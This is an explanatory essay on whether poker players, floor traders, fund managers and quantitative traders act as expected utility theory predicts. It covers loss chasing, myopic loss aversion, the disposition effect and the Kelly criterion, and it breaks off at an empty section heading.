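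Prospect theory can produce the break-even effect because it also assumes that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a player values being down x dollars at −2√x, and she is down $100, for a value of −20. She is offered a bet with a 30 percent chance of winning $100 and a 70 percent chance of losing another $100. She values the bet at 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−2√200) ≈ −19.8, which is slightly better than −20, so she accepts it even though it loses $40 on average.

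Poker players use the word *tilt* for losing control of one's play, usually after a setback. According to *Playing for keeps or just playing with emotion?*, the term comes from pinball, where a frustrated player who shook the machine would see "tilt" appear and lose the game. A poker player may tilt after losing a large bet they were favored to win, and *Sleep or Play Online Poker?* lists fatigue, stress and alcohol among the contributing causes. A player on tilt bets more aggressively and impulsively and finds it hard to stop. Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues (2020), in *Poker as a Domain of Expertise*, treat emotional control as part of poker skill, alongside technical knowledge.

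Tilt and the break-even effect are different failures. A player who calmly prefers long shots when behind has stable preferences, but they concern the session's results rather than total wealth. A player on tilt makes choices they would reject when calm. Both play more hands after a loss, so researchers can rarely tell them apart from betting records alone.

### Looser play after losses

In *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses*, Smith, Levere and Kurtzman (2009) found that experienced players typically changed their style after winning or losing a big pot, most notably by playing less cautiously after a big loss. The economist Allison Schrager apparently describes the same research in her book *An Economist Walks Into a Brothel*, in a passage quoted by the blog The Irrelevant Investor. In more than 500,000 online hands, about two thirds of players were looser (more willing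 to put in money to stay in a hand) after a loss than after a win. The remaining third presumably includes players who became more cautious after a loss, as the house money effect predicts.

*Staying ahead and getting even* (Eil and Lien, 2014) tests Rabin's argument on frequent online players, who have long practice in calculating expected values. Loss aversion, unlike expected utility, predicts that players will become bolder as they move away from even in either direction. Suppose a player counts every dollar lost as two and is otherwise neutral toward risk. When she is exactly even, a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or win $150 is worth ½ × 150 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −25 to her, so she refuses it. When she is $300 ahead or $300 behind, neither outcome takes her across zero, so all the dollars at stake count equally and she accepts.

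Eil and Lien found strong evidence of this only among players who were losing. Players who were behind in a session were more inclined to keep playing and played more aggressively. Players who were ahead reduced their effort and risk-taking, the opposite of the house money effect. A reference point above zero could explain this. If the player in the example hoped to make $300 that evening, being $300 ahead would put her at her reference point, where she turns such bets down.

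Studies like these have typically used cash games, in which players can come and go, so the results are hard to interpret. A player who has just won all of a weak opponent's chips may quit because the opponent has left, while a player who has lost to the same opponent has good reason to stay. Both are maximizing expected utility, but in the data their choices look like loss chasing. Changes in playing style are also ambiguous, because the best way to play against someone depends on earlier hands with them.

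### Quitting in head-to-head tournaments

*Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping* (Lambrecht 2023, revised November 2025) avoids most of these problems by studying small two-player tournaments on PokerStars. Each player pays an entry fee and receives the same number of chips, and they play until one of them has all the chips. The winner collects twice the entry fee, minus a small charge. Nobody can cash out midway, and the next match is against a different opponent.

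The data cover three formats from November 2016 to February 2017: standard matches for $3.50, and fast matches, which start with a third as many chips, for $3.50 and for $60. Lambrecht took the most active 1 percent of players in each format, who had played an average of 262, 586 and 1,025 matches respectively. A break of an hour or more ended a session. Lambrecht tested whether each player's chance of ending the session after a match depended on being ahead or behind, and classified the player only if the relationship was significant at the 1 percent level. Lambrecht calls players *gain-exit* if they stopped more readily when ahead, and *stop-loss* if they stopped more readily when behind.

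| Format | Players | Stop-loss | No detectable pattern | Gain-exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, $3.50 | 148 | 11.5% | 70.3% | 18.2% |
| Fast, $3.50 | 383 | 8.6% | 81.2% | 10.2% |
| Fast, $60 | 92 | 1.1% | 85.9% | 13.0% |

If results had not affected any player's decisions, the test would have classified about 1 percent of the players by chance, so some players clearly do respond to being ahead or behind. The middle column is harder to interpret because the test often misses moderate tendencies. Lambrecht ran it on simulated players with 100 sessions each. When a simulated player continued 80 percent of the time on one side of even and 70 percent on the other, the test detected the pattern in only 35 to 41 percent of cases. It detected nearly all players with a gap of 20 points. The real players in the standard format averaged only 63 sessions, which makes detection harder.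 The test classified 30 percent of them, which is about what one would expect if nearly all of them had a moderate tendency in one direction or the other, or if a minority had a strong tendency and the rest had none.

Better players were more likely to be gain-exit and less likely to be stop-loss. Lambrecht measured skill with Elo ratings, which are calculated from match results, as in chess. A rating ten points higher means a chance of beating a given opponent that is about 1.4 percentage points higher. Lambrecht estimated that ten extra points raised the odds of being gain-exit rather than unclassified by about a fifth and lowered the odds of being stop-loss by about as much. At the $60 tables, only one of 92 players was stop-loss.

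Quitting when ahead does not by itself lower a player's average winnings. Suppose a player in a fair game quits as soon as they are one match up, and otherwise stops after five matches. In 32 such sessions they will on average finish one entry fee ahead 22 times, one behind five times, three behind four times and five behind once, which adds up to zero. The rule produces many small wins and a few large losses, but because the average is unchanged, an expected utility maximizer playing for small stakes would hardly care whether they followed it.

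Gain-exit players earned less because they played worse when behind. They won more often than other players overall, but Lambrecht estimates that their expected profit per match fell by 30 to 50 percent when they started a match behind. For the $60 matches, the estimates imply that a gain-exit player's chance of winning fell only slightly, from about 53.1 to 52.3 percent. But a player needs to win about 51.1 percent of matches to cover the site's charge, so average profit fell from roughly $2.40 to $1.50 a match.

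This result is not very robust, because it loses statistical significance when a session ends only after a break of at least two hours. Under this longer definition, the estimated effect is almost the same size but less precise. Lambrecht suggests that a break of one to two hours may be enough for players to recover. Since the size of the effect barely changes, a simpler explanation is that the test classifies fewer players as gain-exit under the longer definition.

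Gain-exit players played worse when behind, but they did not earn significantly less in total than unclassified players with the same skill rating and number of matches. This comparison probably understates the money lost by chasing, because a player's rating already reflects matches lost that way. Gain-exit players were also about twice as active as unclassified players of similar skill. In an earlier version of the paper, *More skill, less bias?*, Lambrecht compared the groups without these adjustments and found that gain-exit players earned more, because they were better and played more.

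### Could the players have good reasons?

*Fatigue* would lead a maximizer to stop after a long session, whatever the score. It could also explain the drop in performance, if players who are behind have usually been playing for longer. Lambrecht's estimates control for the number of matches played in the session, which made practically no difference to the chance of winning. But the match count is an imperfect measure of tiredness, since a player might start a session after a full day's work.

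*Weak opponents leaving* is a serious problem for the cash-game results but a much smaller one for Lambrecht's, because each match ends on its own and the next opponent is new.

Lambrecht's preferred explanation for why players quit while ahead is that they have income targets. A 1997 study of New York taxi drivers found that they tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount that day, and skilled poker players may do something similar. Even if they do, that wouldn't make them expected utility maximizers, because a daily target is a form of reference dependence. It ties the decision to quit to the day's winnings rather than to wealth, and a player who is $200 up today but $200 down over the week is no richer than one with the opposite record. A target also doesn't explain why anyone would play worse while short of it.

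*Beliefs about one's current form* could justify quitting when behind, since a run of losses may suggest that the player is playing badly or that the opponents are strong that day. But one session's results are very weak evidence of either. Lambrecht calculates that a player one standard deviation better than the opponent would need 89 standard matches, or 1,777 fast ones, to have a 75 percent chance of winning more than half of them. The average session lasted four to eight matches. Luck also has a large effect on results in ordinary hold'em. Palomäki and colleagues show a simulation of 900 equally skilled players over 200,000 hands each, in which the luckiest won more than €15,000 and the unluckiest lost about €5,000. Players who stop after a few losses are therefore either reacting to something other than the results, such as mistakes they noticed, or reading too much into bad luck. Some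 may just not want to transfer more money to the site.

Gain-exit players tend to leave when they are ahead, but accurate beliefs about form would favor continuing, because their matches are worth more then. They still make money on average when behind, so continuing is defensible then too. They may be following mistaken beliefs. Lambrecht suggests that skilled players blame their losses on bad luck and expect the luck to turn. A player who believes a win is due could be maximizing expected utility with inaccurate probabilities, and we can't tell this apart from a preference for getting even using only records of when people quit.

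Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider (2024), in *Skewness Preferences*, analyzed 4.45 million individual choices in online poker between a safe option and a gamble with known odds. Players strongly preferred gambles with a small chance of a large gain, which the researchers consider inconsistent with expected utility. This preference makes the skilled players' habit of quitting when ahead look stranger, because that habit produces frequent small wins and occasional large losses across sessions.

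None of these samples consists of verified professionals. The players are experienced or play often, and Lambrecht expects the most active group to include both people who play for a living and people with a gambling problem, two groups that may overlap. The break-even effect could therefore be weaker among the specialists who played against Libratus, or among anyone who has learned to guard against it.

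According to *Tilt in Online Poker*, experienced players say that their only defense against tilt is to end the session. But a player on tilt is badly placed to decide when to stop. BlackRain79's *Knowing When to Quit for the Day* (2018), a professional's advice to other players, recommends deciding the length of a live session in advance and leaving on time, whether winning or losing. A player who follows this rule quits regardless of results, as a maximizer would, without having to be calm enough at the table to see that they should.

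## Do professional traders obey the axioms of expected utility?

Traders do not fully obey the axioms, even though, like poker professionals, they take risks for a living and find out quickly how they did. In an experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, 30 percent of traders violated independence, compared with 53 percent of students. But traders reacted more strongly than students to how often they saw their results, which should hardly matter to an expected utility maximizer when the stakes are small. In real markets, traders have also taken more risk after losing, as many poker players do.

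### Allais choices at the exchange

Haigh and List (2005), in *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, gave students and Chicago traders a version of the Allais choices with small prizes. Abel (2023), in *The quantum foundations of utility and value*, reprints the lotteries and the counts. People chose first between these two options:

- *Safe*: $7 for certain.
- *Risky*: a 75 percent chance of $7, a 20 percent chance of $10 and a 5 percent chance of nothing.

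They also chose between these:

- *Safe*: a 25 percent chance of $7, otherwise nothing.
- *Risky*: a 20 percent chance of $10, otherwise nothing.

In each pair, both options share a 75 percent chance of the same payoff, which is $7 in the first pair and nothing in the second. The pairs are otherwise identical, so independence requires the same choice in both. Thirty students and 54 traders made both choices at the same time, knowing that only one choice would count, with a 50 percent chance for each.

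| First choice, second choice | Students | Traders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, risky (the Allais pattern) | 13 (43%) | 7 (13%) |
| Risky, safe | 3 (10%) | 9 (17%) |
| Safe, safe | 4 (13%) | 8 (15%) |
| Risky, risky | 10 (33%) | 30 (56%) |

The students violated independence about as often as if they had flipped coins, but they weren't choosing at random. Thirteen of their 16 violations went in the direction Allais predicted, and chance alone would produce a split this lopsided only about one time in fifty. The traders also made 16 violations, but these split seven to nine, which gives no sign of a special attraction to certainty. Carelessness or near-indifference between the options would produce the same split.

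Rabin's argument implies a stricter test than independence. The risky option in each pair is worth 25 cents more on average ($7.25 against $7, and $2 against $1.75), so someone who maximizes the expected utility of total wealth would choose it both times. 56 percent of the traders and 33 percent of the students did so. The eight traders who chose the safer option both times obeyed independence, but they were more cautious than any plausible utility of wealth would make them.

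The traders' advantage disappears when each participant sees only one of the two choices. Eight of 27 traders took the safe option when offered only the first pair, compared with three of 27 offered only the second. For students the counts were 15 of 32 and eight of 32. If participants obeyed the independence axiom, the safe option would be equally popular in both pairs, apart from chance, but in both groups the share choosing it was about 20 percentage points higher for the first pair. Either gap could be due to chance, but the two are nearly the same size. Traders may therefore share some of the students' attraction to certainty and correct for it when they see both choices together. Abel similarly suggests that the students treated the combined problem as two unrelated games, while the traders considered it as a whole.

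This was a fairly easy test, because the prizes were only $7 and $10. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the Allais paradox is most common when the prizes are huge and hypothetical, so traders might do worse if the sums were in the millions. Two choices are also too few to detect errors of ordering and monotonicity, which accounted for most of the students' shortfall in the experiment by Dembo and colleagues.

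Traders may think longer before answering. In *Good Thinking or Gut Feeling?*, traders scored higher than people outside banking on the cognitive reflection test, a set of short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. They also reported a more reflective style of thinking and took more financial risks. Trading might teach people to reflect, or firms might hire people who already do.

### How often traders see their results

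Traders looked much less like expected utility maximizers in an experiment on *myopic loss aversion*, which combines loss aversion with a habit of judging investments over short periods. Consider a bet that wins $2.50 for every dollar staked with a probability of one third and loses the stake otherwise. It gains about 17 cents per dollar on average. To someone who gives losses λ times the weight of equal gains, a $1 bet is worth

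⅓ × 2.5 − ⅔ × λ

which is positive only if λ is below 1.25. Now suppose this person places three such bets and learns only the combined result. She finishes behind only if she loses all three, and the package is worth

(1/27) × 7.5 + (6/27) × 4 + (12/27) × 0.5 − (8/27) × 3λ

which is positive as long as λ is below about 1.56. A person with a λ of 1.4 would therefore refuse the bets one at a time but accept them in threes.

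In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2002) offered this bet to 64 students and 54 people from the Chicago trading floor. The floor group included clerks and exchange employees as well as brokers and people trading for themselves, but they found no statistical difference between these types. Everyone received 100 units in each of nine rounds and chose how many to bet. Half of the participants learned their result after every round. The other half set one bet for three rounds at a time and learned only the total. A unit was worth one cent to a student and four cents to a trader, and the median trader earned about $40 for roughly 25 minutes.

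| Average bet, out of 100 units | Result after every round | Result after every three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 50.9 | 62.5 |
| Traders | about 45 | about 75 |

Traders bet about 30 units more when results came in threes than when they came one at a time, compared with a difference of 12 units for students. Haigh and List had expected professionals to show little or none of the bias. The pattern continued when people bet their own winnings from the first nine rounds. Traders staked about 60 percent of those winnings when results came in threes and less than 40 percent when they came one at a time.

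A trader could lose at most $4 in any of the first nine rounds, so an expected utility maximizer with ordinary wealth should have bet all 100 units every time. The traders gave up about 37 cents a round in expected winnings when they saw the result of every round, and 17 cents when results came in threes. They showed a larger bias than the students, so their behaviour was less consistent, but averaged over the two conditions their bets were slightly closer to the one with the highest expected value. They bet significantly more than the students when results came in threes, and the difference in the other condition was not statistically significant.

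People who received their results in threes also had to keep the same bet for three rounds, so the design doesn't separate the effect of less frequent information from the effect of less freedom to adjust. The bet is also unlike most investments because it loses the whole stake two times in three.

### A two-week test with currency traders

Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, ran the experiment in conditions close to ordinary work. Normann, a technology firm, invited professional traders to try a new trading platform, and the traders did not know they were taking part in research. Each started with £1 million in platform money and could buy and sell one fund. They earned £1 of credit on a related platform for every £500 of profit, an average of about £1,010 in credit.

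The fund followed the dollar's exchange rate against the euro, magnified 300 times, with an extra 2.5 percent added to each upward movement, so it tended to rise. It gained an average of 17 percent over two weeks when tested on the previous year's prices, and rose in 96 percent of two-week periods. The traders knew it was a leveraged dollar fund but did not know the formula.

The researchers randomly assigned traders to see prices every second or every four hours. Both groups could trade whenever they liked, which removed the problem with the Chicago design. An expected utility maximizer can ignore prices they have no use for, so seeing prices more often should not make them worse off on average. But during the last fifth of the test, traders who saw prices every four hours held an average of 36.4 percent of their portfolio in the fund, compared with 27.4 percent for those who saw prices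 every second. The four-hour group's average profit was also 53 percent higher.

The profit figure is less reliable than the difference in holdings. In both groups the average profit was above the 90th percentile, because a few enormous winners pulled it up. One week of extraordinary returns had raised the fund's average gain to 236 percent. A rank-based test, which isn't sensitive to extreme values, did find a significant difference in profits. But the traders with four-hourly prices earned more because they held more of a fund that Larson and colleagues had built to rise. If it had been falling, they would probably have lost more.

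Of the 342 traders who registered, 35 percent never logged in, and the main comparison covers only the roughly 150 who made at least one trade. The price display could have influenced who traded at all, so the groups being compared may differ in other ways despite random assignment.

The difference in holdings could also have arisen without loss aversion. The gap became clear only in the last three days, which Larson and colleagues attribute to the time traders needed to learn that the fund was worth holding. Traders in the four-hourly group saw about 14 prices on average, compared with about 1,555 in the other group. A rising trend is easier to notice in 14 widely spaced prices than in a stream of tiny movements, so the traders with frequent prices may have held less because they were slower to recognize the trend. That mistake about probabilities would not require any special dislike of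 losses. Years of trading experience did not detectably change the effect.

### Professionals who hardly count losses

Private bankers and fund managers violated expected utility in an experiment that measured how they valued gains and losses. As prospect theory predicts, they were risk-averse when choosing between gains and risk-seeking when choosing between losses. They weighted losses more heavily than gains, but the difference was smaller than laboratory studies usually find. Individuals varied widely, and a substantial minority focused on gains and largely ignored losses.

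The way firms pay people could encourage that habit. Suppose a bank pays a trader 10 percent of any profit and takes nothing back after a loss. An even chance of gaining $1 million or losing $1.5 million earns the trader $50,000 on average and costs the bank $300,000, including the trader's pay. A trader who accepts may be maximizing the expected utility of their own pay, even though the trade looks reckless when judged by the bank's money. A trader who fears dismissal after a bad year may instead avoid risks that the bank would welcome.

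Pay schemes like this can't directly explain the Chicago experiments, where people kept what they won and no employer was involved. They could affect the results indirectly if traders bring habits from work into the laboratory, as the online poker players seem to have done in the four-card game. The currency traders also had some reason to ignore losses, because Normann rewarded profits and charged nothing for losses. This incentive should have made both groups bolder, so their modest holdings of the fund are more surprising.

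### What traders do after losing

In *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (2005), Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway studied Chicago Board of Trade traders who traded for their own accounts, so bonuses can't explain their choices. Traders who had lost money in the morning were about 16 percent more likely to take above-average risk in the afternoon than traders who had made money. This resembles the break-even effect in poker. According to Bathala's (2005) summary of the paper, traders with losses also paid for the extra risk by buying contracts at higher prices, and selling them at lower prices, than had prevailed before.

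One morning's result is usually small compared with a trader's wealth, so a morning loss alone should not lead an expected utility maximizer to take more risk in the afternoon. A turbulent market could offer better afternoon opportunities, but turbulence should produce winning mornings about as often as losing ones, so it would not explain why traders take more risk after losses. If the losing traders had learned something valuable, the prices they set should have lasted. Coval and Shumway found that those prices reversed faster than prices set by other traders, which suggests that other traders did not think the trades were based on better information.

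Peter Locke and Steven Mann found that professional futures traders held losing positions longer than winning ones, a habit known as the *disposition effect*. The habit had no measurable immediate cost, but traders who showed it more strongly were less successful later. The habit may have hurt their results, though weaker traders might also just be slower to admit mistakes.

Traders might keep losing positions because they dislike accepting a loss or because they expect the price to recover. *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* (2025) separately measured the risk attitudes and beliefs of each of 237 finance professionals in an experiment. It found the disposition effect in 34 percent of them and attributed it mainly to beliefs. The professionals changed their estimates too little when they received new information about an asset.

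Suppose an asset is equally likely to be strong, rising on 60 percent of days, or weak, rising on 40 percent. After three rises in a row, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, puts the chance that the asset is strong at 77 percent. An owner who raises the estimate only to 60 percent undervalues the asset and will sell too readily. After three falls, the same owner is too optimistic and keeps the asset. Both decisions could maximize expected utility given the owner's beliefs, so the error is in how the owner revised those beliefs. On this evidence, trading records alone can't establish that someone who holds on to assets that have fallen is loss-averse.

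Professionals handle evidence better than students in some tasks. In *Information Cascades*, another experiment with Chicago Board of Trade professionals, participants drew on private clues and on public signals from other people's choices. Those people may have been copying one another, in which case their agreement adds little information. Across more than 1,500 decisions by students and professionals, the professionals were better at judging how informative a public signal was. They also followed Bayes' rule about equally well whether the problem involved gains or losses, whereas the students did not.

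Selling winners and keeping losers can also be the right policy. Some prices tend to return to an average level. A high oil price, for example, encourages producers to pump more, which brings the price back down. A trader in such an asset has reason to sell after a recent gain and wait after a recent loss. In *When the disposition effect proves to be rational*, Guenther and Lordan (2023) gave 193 professional traders decisions about assets with and without this tendency. The traders' disposition effect was in the direction consistent with profit maximization. Counting every sale of a winner as a bias would therefore misjudge some traders who understand their market.

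### Fund managers who buy well and sell badly

Buying and selling stocks require much the same knowledge, so a fund manager who maximized expected returns should be about equally good at both. In 2023, Klakow Akepanidtaworn, Rick Di Mascio, Alex Imas and Lawrence Schmidt published a study of 783 institutional portfolios, worth an average of $573 million, with 4.4 million trades between 2000 and 2016. They compared each purchase with buying more of a randomly chosen stock the manager already held. Over the following year, the stocks the managers bought outperformed the randomly chosen ones by more than one percentage point.

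When selling, the managers did worse by roughly 80 basis points a year than if they had sold a different, randomly chosen stock from the same portfolio. These figures describe the stocks traded, and the effect on a whole fund depends on how much of it the manager trades.

The researchers traced the poor selling decisions to a shortcut. Managers were much more likely to sell stocks with very good or very bad recent returns than stocks with middling ones. The usual disposition effect doesn't explain this pattern, since they sold their biggest losers as well as their biggest winners. Their purchases showed no comparable pattern. Their selling decisions were also considerably better on days when a company announced its earnings, presumably because the news made them think about the company's prospects and not just its recent price.

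Selling badly is a failure to maximize within the task, but it doesn't violate an axiom, because a manager may sincerely expect each sale to turn out well. Skilled managers could repeat this failure for years without noticing. They can see every day how the stocks they hold are performing, but a stock disappears from the accounts once they sell it, so someone has to keep following it to find out whether the sale was a mistake.

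## How do quantitative traders decide how much to bet?

Quantitative traders mostly let formulas and software set the size of their positions, which protects them from shortcuts like the one that led the fund managers to sell badly. The best-known formula, the *Kelly criterion*, maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and portfolio software does something similar for many investments at once. At work, these traders therefore come closer to expected utility theory than poker players or floor traders do. But people still choose what the software maximizes, add limits that can break the independence axiom, and sometimes overrule the result. Quantitative firms publish very little about how they bet, so the evidence comes mainly from practitioners' accounts, regulatory disclosures and failures such as Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998.

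### The Kelly criterion

Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly, at even money, on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Each dollar bet on heads gains 20 cents on average, so betting everything on every flip gives the highest expected value, but the first tails leaves the gambler with nothing. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found a better rule in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler who gets baseball results early over an unreliable private wire and asked how fast that gambler's money could grow.

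Let the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of current capital each time. A win multiplies capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so after n bets with W wins and L losses, a starting capital of X₀ becomes

Xₙ = X₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the growth per bet:

(1/n) log(Xₙ/X₀) = (W/n) log(1 + f) + (L/n) log(1 − f)

Over many bets, the share of wins approaches the probability of winning, p, and the share of losses approaches q = 1 − p. Growth per bet therefore approaches

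g(f) = p log(1 + f) + q log(1 − f)

This is highest at f = p − q, where its slope, p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f), equals zero. For the 60 percent coin, the gambler should stake 20 percent of capital on every flip.

The quantity g(f) is also the expected change in the logarithm of capital from a single bet, so maximizing growth is the same as maximizing expected utility with u(x) = log x. But Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, and wrote that his reason had "nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attached to money. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but never reinvest his winnings, Kelly thought he should maximize expected value.

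Here is what different stakes produce over 300 flips, starting with $25:

| Share of capital staked | Growth per flip | Median result | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5% | $2,279 | $9,506 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 2.0% | $10,504 | $3.2 million |
| 40% | −0.2% | $12 | $266 billion |
| 100% | total loss | $0 | $14 trillion trillion |

At twice the Kelly stake, growth is slightly negative. One win and one loss together multiply capital by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the extra heads don't quite make up for that loss. The average result keeps rising with the stake only because a few extremely lucky sequences pay enormous sums. A gambler who stakes everything each time needs 300 heads in a row to avoid losing it all, which has a chance of less than 1 in 10⁶⁶.

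### Growth or utility?

The mathematician Edward Thorp, who invented card counting in blackjack, learned of Kelly's paper in 1960 and used the rule in casinos and then in a hedge fund. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) gives two main arguments for the rule. The first is that, in the long run, a Kelly bettor's capital will almost surely outgrow that of anyone with an essentially different strategy, by a factor that increases without limit. The second is that a Kelly bettor reaches a distant target in the shortest expected time.

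Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but denied that it gave everyone a reason to bet this way. In a paper first published in 1979, Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, concedes that the Kelly bettor will almost certainly beat someone who follows Samuelson's own taste for risk. His objection was that finishing ahead with near certainty is not the same as maximizing expected utility. Take a woman whose utility is −1/x, which makes her more cautious than someone with logarithmic utility. On the 60 percent coin she should choose f to maximize

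−0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f)

and the answer is about 10 percent. It stays at 10 percent whether she has one flip left or a million. She knows that a Kelly bettor will almost surely end up richer, but she gives more weight to the rare runs of bad luck in which the Kelly bettor ends up much poorer.

Those runs can be very bad. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, describes 1,000 simulated gamblers who each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, with an expected gain of 14 percent of the stake on every bet. Those who bet the full Kelly stake finished with a median of $17,269, and 166 multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but 130 failed to make a profit and the worst result was $18. At half the Kelly stake, the median was $8,043, only one gambler gained a hundredfold, 46 failed to make a profit and the worst result was $145. Ziemba, who recommends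 Kelly betting, agrees that Samuelson's objections are theoretically correct.

More recent theory supports Paul Samuelson. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (2025), Maya Eden, Larry Samuelson and Jakub Steiner show that unlikely runs of good or bad years usually determine the best choice for a long-term expected utility maximizer. Someone with a utility function like −1/x bets as a Kelly bettor would if the odds were worse. The woman in the example stakes what a Kelly bettor would stake on a coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time. People bolder than the Kelly bettor act as if the odds were better than they are. The Kelly criterion therefore maximizes expected utility for people whose utility is logarithmic, but a professional who bets less isn't making a mistake.

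### Why practitioners bet less than Kelly

Many practitioners bet less than the Kelly amount, often about half. Thorp calculates that half Kelly gives three quarters of the growth but cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting capital from one in two to one in eight. In his experience, most gamblers and investors strongly prefer half Kelly.

The other reason for caution is that traders have to estimate their edge, unlike gamblers who know a coin's odds. Suppose a gambler stakes 20 percent of capital on each flip because he believes the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but the true figure is 55 percent. The best stake is then 10 percent, which produces growth of 0.5 percent per flip, while staking 20 percent produces almost no growth. Thorp expects traders to overestimate their edge more often than they underestimate it, because a strategy may have looked good in past data partly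 by luck, and because successful strategies attract competitors.

Someone with logarithmic utility should not bet less merely because they are unsure of the probability. If 55 and 65 percent seem equally likely, the average is still 60 percent and the right opening stake is still 20 percent. Betting a fraction of Kelly makes sense if the estimate is probably too high, or if the bettor is more cautious than logarithmic utility implies. Both reasons are consistent with expected utility. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) arrives at half Kelly for a nearly fair coin by subtracting a penalty for fluctuations in log wealth. Samuelson had objected that criteria of this type are generally inconsistent with expected utility.

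### Sixty-one people and a biased coin

Few people work out the Kelly rule on their own. Victor Haghani, a former partner at LTCM, and Richard Dewey, who worked at the asset manager PIMCO, gave 61 people $25 each and 30 minutes to bet on a simulated coin. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017) describes the players as mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, including 14 junior employees of two leading asset managers. The instructions stated in bold that the coin would land heads 60 percent of the time. Players could bet any part of their balance on heads or tails and kept whatever they had at the end, up to a cap of $250. They learned what the cap was only when they placed a bet that could reach it.

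Seventeen players (28 percent) went bust, finishing with less than $2, and 13 (21 percent) reached the cap or came close. The other 31 finished with an average of $75. The average payout across all 61 players was $91. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, staking a constant 10, 15 or 20 percent of the balance on heads gave about a 95 percent chance of reaching the cap and an expected payout of just under $240. That benchmark is a little generous because it requires about 300 flips. The players made an average of 119, partly because some went bust or reached the cap early.

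The average stake was 15 percent of the balance, a sensible amount, but individual players switched between very small and very large stakes. Eighteen players staked everything on a single flip. Some raised their stakes after losing, apparently to recover their money, and others bet small constant amounts. Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them did little better than break even or double their money.

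A player's taste for risk might explain cautious or aggressive stakes, but it can't justify betting on tails, because the same stake on heads offers the same prizes with better odds to anyone who believes the coin favors heads. Of the 61 players, 41 bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. Such bets violate monotonicity, the kind of plain error that accounted for much of the inconsistency among the Californian students. Some players may have doubted the stated odds, since a quarter of those who answered a later question didn't believe them. But the 13 who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so just after a string of heads, which suggests they thought tails was due.

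Haghani's investment firm, Elm Wealth, later repeated the exercise with real markets. *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes 118 finance-trained young adults who each received $50 and could bet on stocks and bonds with borrowed money. They saw 15 front pages of the Wall Street Journal a day early, with market prices blacked out. They guessed the market's direction correctly on only 51.5 percent of trades, and 16 percent of them went bust. None would have gone bust if they had made the same guesses with steady, moderate stakes. Five very successful traders also played, and all made money. They were right 63 percent of the time, skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on a few. Elm Wealth attributes most of their advantage to bet sizing, but it also sells advice on that subject, and five hand-picked traders are a small sample.

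Language models made a similar mistake. In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (June 2026), Bell, Haghani and White gave the newspaper game to versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All four explained Kelly betting well when asked about a coin, then bet far too much on stocks and bonds. A high-reasoning version of Gemini gained an average of 8.3 percent a day, but with a daily standard deviation of about 53 percent. Capital grows at roughly the average return minus half the variance, or 0.083 − 0.533²/2 ≈ −6 percent a day, and the model lost 47 percent of its capital. The models bet much less when the researchers told them to read Elm Wealth's book on bet sizing first, and even Gemini made a profit. Newer models have since replaced these.

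### From a coin to a portfolio

A fund that holds hundreds of positions needs a version of the rule that accounts for how they move together. The economist Robert Merton supplied much of the theory in 1969, in a dissertation that Samuelson supervised, as Elm Wealth (2017) recounts. For a single investment with expected return m, volatility s and a risk-free rate r, Merton's rule is to hold a share of wealth equal to

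(m − r) / (γ s²)

where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. Setting γ to 1 gives the Kelly criterion.

Systematic funds, which trade by fixed procedures, typically extend this in several steps. They forecast how much each investment will earn above cash. They estimate a *covariance matrix*, a table of how much each investment fluctuates and how closely each pair moves together. Software then looks for the holdings w that maximize

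Σ wᵢ μᵢ − (γ/2) Σ Σ wᵢ wⱼ Cᵢⱼ − trading costs

where μᵢ is the forecast for investment i and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of investments i and j. The first term rewards expected return and the second penalizes risk.

Suppose two stocks should each beat cash by 4 percent a year with a volatility of 20 percent, and γ is 2. If they move independently, the best portfolio puts 50 percent of capital in each. If their correlation is 0.8, it puts only 28 percent in each, because owning both reduces risk much less. Suppose the fund already holds 25 percent of each. Moving to 28 percent would be worth about 0.001 percent of capital over the next month. If trading costs 0.1 percent of the amount traded, the move would cost about 0.006 percent of capital, so the software leaves the holdings alone.

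This is close to expected utility maximization, because expected return minus a penalty for variance approximates expected utility well when gains and losses are small relative to capital. Thorp uses the same formula with γ = 1 as the Kelly rule for a portfolio. But the quality of the answer depends on the forecasts. If stocks return 11 percent a year with a volatility of 15 percent, and cash returns 6 percent, Thorp finds that the Kelly investor should hold stocks worth 2.22 times their capital. If borrowing costs 8 percent instead of 6, the figure falls to 1.33. If US stocks fell 23 percent in a day, as they did in October 1987, an investor holding 2.22 times their capital in stocks would lose half their capital.

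### Limits from outside the objective

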